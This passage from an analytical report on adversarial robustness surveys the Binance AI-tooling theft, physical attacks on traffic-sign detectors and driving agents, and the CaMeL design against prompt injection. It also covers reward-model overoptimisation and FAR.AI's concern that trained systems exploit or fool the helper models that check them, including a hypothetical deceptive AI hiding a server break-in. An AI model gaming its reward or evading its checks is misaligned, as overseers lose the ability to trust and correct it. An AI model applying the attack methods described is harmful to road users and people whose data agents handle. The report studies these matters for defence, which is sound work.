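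*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's description of the tool's role, "compromised internal AI tooling", which is one item in a list of techniques. Neither account establishes how the attackers used the tool. They may have manipulated its model with injected text, altered its software or simply used it with the engineer's own access. In the last case, a perfectly robust model would not have stopped them, because it would have followed what appeared to be an authorised employee's instructions. The theft is therefore not evidence that prompt injection or adversarial examples work in practice.

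It is also unclear whether the AI tool was essential. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, whose company makes a system for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, describes the other steps as familiar methods and says, "None of it required a model." He thinks the new element was that the victim had AI that the attackers could use.

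The findings are also provisional. They come from Binance itself, which has hired an outside firm to check them. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies any role.

The case does illustrate how little a high success rate helps when one failure is enough. Greig reports that Binance stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. The case also illustrates how attackers can use access to one part of a system to reach others. The second engineer's computer did not control the wallets, but the attackers could use it and the AI tool to reach the developers whose computers mattered.

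### Would stricter specifications solve the problem?

One might reply that every such failure comes from a badly specified part. If the classifier's designers had known about the stretching step, they would have asked for robustness to 80/255. On this view, engineers should state precisely what each part needs from its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and a system of correct parts will then be correct.

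This is sound reasoning, and the conditions under which it works are easy to state. Suppose part i guarantees an output property Gᵢ whenever its input has the property Aᵢ. A chain of parts is safe if three things hold:

- every input that the attacker can produce satisfies A₁
- each guarantee Gᵢ implies the next requirement Aᵢ₊₁
- the last guarantee rules out the harm in question.

The night camera can meet these conditions. Its software multiplies perturbations by ten and the classifier is certified for perturbations up to 8/255, so the two together are certified for perturbations up to 0.8/255 at the camera. If the camera stores colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the smallest possible change to a value is 1/255, so the combined guarantee is correct but covers no attack.

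Longer chains make this worse. If each of five steps can double a perturbation, the perturbation allowed at the start is 1/32 of what the last part can withstand. Certified radii are already small, and existing certificates cover only some inputs. If three parts each had LipNeXt's 55.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42, there might be no input for which all three were certified.

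Specifications work best when a few measurable quantities determine what is safe. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks verified with Reluplex take inputs such as distance, direction and speed, so engineers can write down the situations in which a network must give a certain warning. Nobody can write down in the same way which images still show a pedestrian. An ℓ∞ budget only approximates that condition, and it leaves out a one-pixel shift of the image, which another network may introduce.

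Harm from combining models is a more basic obstacle, because it is not a property of any single model's output. The capable model in Jones and colleagues' experiments satisfied any reasonable specification for a programming assistant. A stricter specification could forbid every answer that someone might use for harm, but it would make the model much less useful. Jones and colleagues point out that even a model that was good only at explaining information, for example by summarising server logs, could prepare difficult material for a weaker model. A specification that distinguished harmful uses from innocent ones would have to refer to the user's intentions and to every other model the user can access, and the list of models keeps changing.

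Requirements about where an input comes from raise a similar difficulty. A service that signs every request that carries valid credentials can meet its specification even when a thief is using stolen ones. Its designers assumed that only authorized people would hold the credentials, and nothing in the service's design can guarantee that.

For agents, a rule about text, such as "never follow instructions from a web page", is too strict for users who want help with installation steps, and it is too hard to check. A rule about actions can be much more exact. Ordinary software can enforce "make no payment to an account that the user has not approved" without interpreting any text, and the rule holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The attacker can still cause harm through payments to approved accounts or through tools the rule doesn't cover.

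## Can a system hold when its models are weak?

A system that fails only when all of its models fail can be more robust than any one of them. Suppose such a system has three models, each robust on 70% of inputs. In the worst case, all three fail on the same 30%, and the system is robust on 70%. If the failures are independent, all three fail on 0.3³, or 2.7%, of inputs, and the system is robust on 97.3%.

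The attacker also has to fool all three models with the same altered input. One perturbation of an image may fool the first model and another may fool the second, while no single perturbation fools both. If the models were tested separately, that image would count as a failure for both, even though no attack on it defeats the system.

Robust networks are unlikely to fail independently, because adversarial examples made for one often fool others, as Croce and colleagues found. If the first model fails on 30% of inputs, the second on 60% of those, and the third on 80% of the inputs that defeat both, then all three fail on 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14.4%, and the system is robust on the other 85.6%. An attacker who knows all three models can also search for a perturbation that raises their combined loss, instead of relying on transfer.

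A system that needs only one of its models to be right is also hard to build, because it has to identify which answer is right. If three models are each robust on 70% of inputs, a majority vote fails whenever two of them fail. The vote is robust on 78.4% of inputs if the failures are independent, but on only 55% in the worst case, which is less than a single model.

Another option is to act on any alarm. A car that brakes when any of three detectors reports a pedestrian will miss a real pedestrian only if all three detectors do. But an attacker needs to fool only one detector to make the car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, so this design makes false alarms easier to cause.

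### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

A car has some redundancy even with a single model, because its camera records each road sign many times as the car approaches. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector would make a car run the sign.

The researchers printed full-size adversarial signs and filmed them from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres. They measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the car's sign detections as often as the detectors had missed the real sign, and let the rest of the software drive. This software included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and standard controls for steering and speed. They made ten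 runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign 5.2% to 71.2% of the time, averaged over the distance bands, but none caused a violation.

The tracker was the main reason. It starts to follow an object after the detector has reported it in a few consecutive frames and, with Apollo's settings, drops it only after six misses in a row. Under one attack, its detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake. If misses are independent, the chance that a given six frames are all misses is below one in a million.

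The detector scores were also misleading. The 71.2% came from the RP₂ attack on the YOLO v2 detector, which could not detect even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine distance bands were beyond that range, and nearly every frame in them counted as a success for the attack. In the four nearer bands, the detector missed the attacked sign 35% of the time and the ordinary one 24% of the time.

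Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks, RP₂ and FTE, to account for the whole car. They optimised only for distances at which missing the sign would matter, from the braking distance to the farthest distance at which the detector could recognise it. Within those limits, they weighted each apparent size of the sign by how often it occurs in a real approach.

| Attack and detector | Sign missed, original | Sign missed, redesigned | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
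|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

A gain of about 20 points against the detector could thus turn an attack that never worked into one that always did. The earlier attacks had failed because they were poorly matched to the car, and an attacker who knew the car could correct that.

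Whether an attack caused a violation also depended on the car's braking and tracker settings. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. One that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36 metres, so it has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attacks work better. With the gentler braking, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

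The pipeline also protected pedestrians less well than it protected stop signs. An existing attack that uses a pattern printed on a T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned version caused them in 82%.

All of these attacks were white-box. The simulation deleted detections at random from frame to frame, but real misses probably come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, and a run of misses is what defeats a tracker. The 0% may therefore be somewhat too favourable to the car.

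### Cars that remember signs

Attacks on commercial cars date back to at least 2019, when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first success, using altered speed-limit signs. Much of the team behind the stop-sign simulation later ran a broader test, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands and drove them past attacked signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

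The cars' software is secret, so the researchers built three published hiding attacks on each of two publicly available detectors. Across the cars and two types of sign, this gave 30 combinations, and they tried each one three times. Two combinations hid a stop sign from one of the cars every time, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

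Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign and its location in memory until they have passed it, however long that takes, which could help explain the difference. They put a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To plant a false sign, it has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability f in each of m independent stretches of road, the chances are

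hiding: fᵐ

planting: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

If f is 50% and there are five stretches, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting succeeds 97% of the time. A test that averages over frames would give a 50% success rate for both attacks.

A version of this formula, applied to the researchers' white-box measurements, reduced the success rate of RP₂ from 56.8% to 6.6% and that of FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%. It also reversed the ranking of the hiding and planting versions of SIB. On detectors that the attack had not seen, hiding had looked more effective frame by frame, but when memory was taken into account, hiding succeeded 12.4% of the time and planting 64.2%.

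These are calculations, not results from tests on cars, and they assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. The same printed sign probably works or fails in several stretches together, which would make hiding easier than the formula predicts and planting harder.

Memory also doesn't explain which cars resisted, since the only car that was fooled has it and the only car without it was never fooled. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential factor, and the attacks could equally have failed because the cars' detectors differ from the public ones.

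Tests on real cars give some support to the claim that these systems are vulnerable to false signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that pass for logos or graffiti but that a detector identifies as a traffic sign. The pictures succeeded 97% of the time against the sign recognition of two leading car brands. In tests of a complete driving system, they caused needless emergency stops every time, while earlier attacks of this kind never did. Those earlier failures suggest that planting a false sign is still not easy, even though memory helps the attacker.

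### Complete driving agents in 2026

A separate tracker protected the simulated car at stop signs, but newer designs may not have one. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe an industry trend towards end-to-end systems, in which a network turns camera images into driving decisions with few steps in between. In several studies from 2026, researchers attacked such systems as a whole.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could lead a self-driving car to the wrong destination without making it crash. In simulations, a vehicle in front displayed images on a rear screen and changed them in response to the victim's movements to keep it on the attacker's route. With each of two driving agents, the victim ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, even though it kept trying to return to its own route. A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the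 image reduced the attack's successes on short routes only from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. Repeated observation gives a car many chances to recover from an error, but here the attacker could also keep renewing the error.

A weaker attack in the same simulator had less success. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put an altered picture of a red flower on pedestrians' shirts to make a car detect a stop sign. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, even though the agent reported more stop signs than pedestrians. Two pedestrians who each wore half the picture and walked along with the car stopped it in five runs of ten. But the unaltered flower stopped it in three runs, and plain shirts stopped it in one. Ten runs are too few to tell these rates apart, so much of the effect may come from the red flower's resemblance to a stop sign.

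In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the cameras and left the other sensors working. One driving agent, Transfuser, scored a perfect 100 on their test route without an attack, but only 0.13 when they blurred every frame and 36 when they blurred one frame in eleven. Interfuser, which has a safety controller that limits its actions, fell only from 74 to 70 when they blurred one frame in eleven, but to 1.5 when they blurred every frame. The controller also made Interfuser so cautious that, with no attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Some attacks raised its score to 100, so results on this single route must vary a great deal by chance.

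The evidence on printed patches is more limited. In *Off the Rails* (2026), the patches doubled the collision rate of two planners on one recorded drive, from 16.7% to 33.3%, but that could mean as little as one extra collision in six scenes. Across all the recorded drives, the share of situations in which one planner came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

### Keeping commands apart from data

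Unlike the trackers and sign memories in these cars, CaMeL was built to stop attackers. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced it as a design for language-model agents. The design assumes that hidden instructions will sometimes fool the model, and limits what can happen when they do.

Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting." An ordinary agent reads the meeting notes before it decides what to do next, which exposes it to prompt injection. CaMeL divides the work:

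1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, find Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program step by step.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a second model extracts the address or the name. This model cannot use any tools.
4. The software labels every value with its origin and with who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy.

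An instruction in the notes to forward the user's whole mailbox has no effect, because the program has no such step and the second model cannot add one. The notes could still cause the second model to return an attacker's address as Bob's. The policy can prevent this, for example by allowing a document to be sent only to people who already have access to it.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change which steps the program contains and that no tool call can break the policy. This guarantee does not depend on either model being robust. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the design treats the model as a black box, and contrasts it with a sandbox, which only controls which services an agent can reach. A sandbox that allows email will also allow an email that leaks private data, whereas CaMeL checks where the contents of each message came from.

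CaMeL makes an agent moderately less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, it completed 77% of them with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

The design leaves several problems open. An attacker can still corrupt an answer without changing any step, for instance by making the second model summarise an email falsely. Someone also has to write the policies, and if these are too strict, the software will ask for approval so often that the user stops reading the requests. The design suits tasks that the planning model can lay out in advance, but it is a poor fit for a request such as "do what this email asks", where the untrusted text is supposed to determine the steps.

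The software that enforces the rules can also have flaws. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove where information can flow. For example, an error message can change what a program does next and so reveal something about a private value. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with only bounded loops and simple conditions.

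### What a system-level test has to include

A test of the system must run the whole pipeline in a closed loop, so that each action affects the next input. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for doing this on physical hardware, and *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that connects a simulator to real vehicles.

The pipeline also has to perform its ordinary task. When Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked for an agent to attack, they found only one among 27 that stopped properly at stop signs. The other 26 might have passed a test for needless stops because they responded too little to signs.

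The test should count the consequence that matters, such as a collision, a traffic violation or a forbidden payment. It should measure errors in both directions, because sign memory and braking on any alarm reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. It should also compare the attack with no attack and, where possible, with a harmless change that looks similar. Without the unaltered flower for comparison, the shirts would have looked like much stronger evidence for adversarial patches.

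Finally, the system has to be tested against an attacker who knows its design. Sahu and colleagues' attack detector classified all 4,450 test images correctly, but it had been trained on the same three kinds of attack, and none of the attackers tried to evade it. They argue that evasion would require sound waves or electromagnetic signals too precise to produce in practice. That may be true of two of the attacks, but the third alters the digital image directly and needs no such signal.

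The same gap limits what a manufacturer can conclude from the commercial car tests. Their 6.67% success rate is for attackers who knew nothing about the cars' software. In the simulator, knowing the braking distance and the detector's range was enough to raise the violation rate from 0% to about 70% on average. A determined attacker could buy one of the cars and measure both.

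## How much does adversarial robustness matter for AI safety?

Adversarial robustness matters most when safety depends on one model's judgement and a person or a training process is searching for that model's mistakes. It matters much less when nobody gains from an error or when ordinary software can limit the damage. Researchers disagree about how many important uses are of the first kind, and about whether making AI more capable will be enough to solve the problem.

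### Misuse and sabotage

The most direct argument that robustness matters is that people attack models already in use. A model that refuses to help with weapons or hacking protects the public only if it still refuses when someone keeps rephrasing the request. Attackers can also turn a model against its user, for instance with a prompt injection.

Adaptive attacks broke nearly every language-model defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, which is good evidence that models are vulnerable in this way. The harm is harder to estimate. A jailbreak adds little if a search engine would have given the same answer, so the danger depends on what the model lets attackers do that they could not do otherwise. If models gain more dangerous abilities, the same rate of successful jailbreaks will do more damage. But refusing every harmful request would not prevent the misuse that Jones and colleagues demonstrated,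 in which a capable model gave only harmless answers.

### How rarely must a safety-critical system fail?

Where a failure could kill someone, standards for vehicles and industrial equipment allow at most one failure per billion seconds of operation, or about 32 years. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images. At ten images a second, it would make about 0.6 errors per second. Constant attack, within the usual limit on how much each image can be changed, would raise that to 2.6 errors per second.

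The first rate is over 600 million times too high, and the second is over 2.6 billion times too high. Removing the adversarial weakness would reduce the second rate only by a factor of four, so a design in which a single wrong label causes an accident would still be unsafe. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for safeguards around the model, such as trackers that combine many frames, than for robustness.

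The comparison is also rough because a wrong label is not always dangerous and these limits mainly concern faults that occur by chance. To convert robust accuracy into failures per hour, an engineer would need to know how often attacks occur. Dividing successful attacks by computing time gives a figure in the right units, but a faster chip would then count as less safe.

Attacks are still useful for testing such systems. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in a billion fails, a tester would need about three billion random trials without a failure. Searching for failures can reveal a problem with far less effort, but it cannot prove that none exists.

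### When training attacks the judge

Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Training favours any answer that the reward model overrates, so it searches for the reward model's errors much as PGD searches for a classifier's, even though nobody intends an attack.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then either selected the language model answers that a proxy scored highest or trained the language model to score well with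 the proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

One of their methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured how far either method had moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed

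best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α measures the early benefit of optimisation, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that benefit. The table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and two values of β, all invented.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
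| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With the larger β, the gold score peaks when there are about 148 answers to choose from. With more answers, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Halving β doubles the maximum gold score and moves the peak beyond the end of the table.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

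The overrated answers are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the search changes the whole answer, including its true quality. The experiment also does not capture any difference between the gold model and real people. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

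Later work found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the answers and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same rise and fall and examines how far a developer should optimise when the reward model has learned from a given number of comparisons.

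### Will worst-case performance keep lagging?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, extends this concern to most plans for keeping advanced AI under control. Those plans usually rely on "helper" models to train or check a main system. If the helpers make errors, the main system may learn to exploit those errors instead of behaving well.

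The essay rates each plan by the main system's ability and incentive to do this. The risk is high for a reward model, because fooling it directly improves the main system's training score. The risk is lower when a system imitates human demonstrations, but imitation limits the system to roughly human performance. A tool that only inspects the finished system gives it little incentive to cheat. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the system passes, they are in effect searching for a system that fools the tool.

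This argument depends on models remaining much weaker in the worst case than on average. The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they will solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never will. It counts the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if many smaller failures remain possible. These are the authors' subjective forecasts, based mainly on the decade of limited progress on images and the successful attacks on superhuman Go programs.

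The essay proposed comparing trends in standard and robust accuracy to see whether the gap is closing. The CIFAR-10 results in this report allow a simple version of that test. From Mądry and colleagues' network to the leaderboard's 2024 record, the error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.3% on unaltered images and from 56.0% to 26.3% under attack. Both rates roughly halved, so the record network was still about four times as likely to be wrong under attack as on unaltered images. For Wu and colleagues' later transformer, the ratio was almost six. Robust accuracy has improved a great deal but has not caught up with standard accuracy. However, results from one small image collection are weak evidence about future helper models.

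### Do real attackers need adversarial examples?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have had little reason to prioritise the defences that researchers study. They found no incident in the public AI Incident Database that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data on 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike the training data. In a small group of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

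A 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors provided similar evidence. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real products also have more than one line of defence. In Facebook's spam filter, for example, the first layers block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer.

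This is real evidence, but it has gaps. An attack that made the detector confidently accept a phishing page would not have appeared among the uncertain cases. The incident database includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues say of the claim in their title, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detection systems, but it cites the same researchers instead of new evidence.

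An attacker doesn't need gradients to exploit the weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best ones. This may take more attempts but can cause the same kind of error. People also jailbreak language models by hand. The objection is therefore a good argument against treating gradient attacks on images as the main threat, as Gilmer and colleagues had already argued, but it doesn't do much to show that robustness in general is unimportant.

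### Are ordinary errors worse?

At a 2025 conference, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies would lose more from a robust model's ordinary errors than they would gain in protection. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and a robust model is less accurate by z. Their calculation favours the robust model by assuming that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks make the robust one no less accurate. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

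z = A · p.

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. Few robust image classifiers lose so little accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, they lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, and that doesn't include the cost of robust training.

The conclusion changes if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a bank that lends money by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, while a criminal may move it beyond the bank's reach. For the leading robust CIFAR-10 network, the threshold is attacks on 7.3% of inputs if successful attacks and ordinary errors are equally harmful. It falls to 0.8% if a successful attack is ten times as harmful, and to 0.08% if it is a hundred times as harmful.

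Holding p fixed also leaves out how attackers respond, since a weakness that earns money will attract more attacks. The formula is sound, so the dispute is mostly about costs and attack rates, which differ between companies and are rarely public. For a shop's recommendation system, Raff and colleagues are probably right. Their reasoning is much less reassuring for a model that could help kill many people with a single answer, because no number of ordinary successes would make up for that.

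### Could capability or good design solve it?

More capable models may make fewer exploitable errors. In its essay, FAR.AI treats this as a serious possibility because pre-training makes image classifiers more robust and many adversarial examples seem to result from plain incompetence. It also points to cryptography, where codebreakers defeated new ciphers for decades until designers produced some that have withstood every practical attack. AI that automates research could speed up a similar change in favour of defenders.

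The evidence so far is mixed on whether more capable AI systems will be more robust. Howe and colleagues found that larger language models shifted the balance towards defence, but KataGo's superhuman skill at Go did not protect it from attackers that lose to amateurs. Better AI also helps attackers, who can already use AI agents to design attacks. Predictions that greater capability will solve the problem, or that it never will, extrapolate far beyond these results.

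The evidence for system design is stronger, at least for some tasks. CaMeL limits what a fooled model can do. In its essay, FAR.AI was most optimistic about methods like this, which tolerate vulnerable models. It suggests keeping the main system away from its helpers and using several different kinds of helper, so that one may detect what another misses.

This approach is hard to apply to a reward model. Ordinary software can enforce a rule about payments, but it cannot check whether a reward model has scored an essay too highly. Developers can instead limit how far they optimise or collect new human judgements as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the reward model at k equal stages would add βd log k to the final score under reinforcement learning. This untested result assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage. Collecting new judgements also relies on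 people noticing the reward model's errors, which gets harder as the main system's work becomes more difficult to judge.

### Could some weakness be useful?

A commenter on FAR.AI's essay suggested that a lack of robustness could help people discover what a dishonest AI is hiding. If an AI had secretly broken into a server, for example, a tester might be able to jailbreak it into admitting this, whereas a perfectly robust AI could keep the secret.

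This is a reasonable argument against assuming that every increase in robustness makes AI safer. It applies to the AI under suspicion, while the systems that inspect it still need to be robust. But criminals can exploit the same lack of robustness, and an AI that can influence its own training might remove the weakness before anyone used it. A failed jailbreak would not show that the AI was honest, and a confession would need checking because a jailbroken model can make things up. The claim that such tests would work on a capable, deceptive AI is a forecast, and the commenter still guessed that greater robustness would do more good than harm.

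### What the authorities ask for

European law treats adversarial examples as a security problem. For high-risk uses such as medical devices and hiring, the AI Act requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including "adversarial examples or model evasion" (European Commission, *Article 15*, paragraph 5). The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental errors and faults, and places deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". A provider who relied on the word "robustness" alone could look for the duties on deliberate attacks in the wrong paragraph. They also note that Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most researchers test single models. A RobustBench score would therefore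 be incomplete evidence of compliance.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to those built into products from August 2, 2028. The European Commission said the new dates should allow technical standards to be ready first.

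The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives developers and security staff common terms for attacks but does not set a minimum standard for robustness. For predictive models, such as classifiers, it covers evasion, poisoning of training data and attacks on privacy. For generative models, it adds misuse. According to NIST, it also discusses possible defences and the limitations of existing ones.

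The planned European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, may be more specific. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as providing objective criteria for decisions about technical solutions, including those against adversarial examples. It was a draft in mid-2026, when DIN, the German standards body, listed it for public comment until July 15. If the Commission accepts a final version as a harmonised standard, systems that meet it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The tests it accepts will then matter a great deal, because if a fixed list of attacks were enough, a provider could pass with a defence that merely hides its errors.
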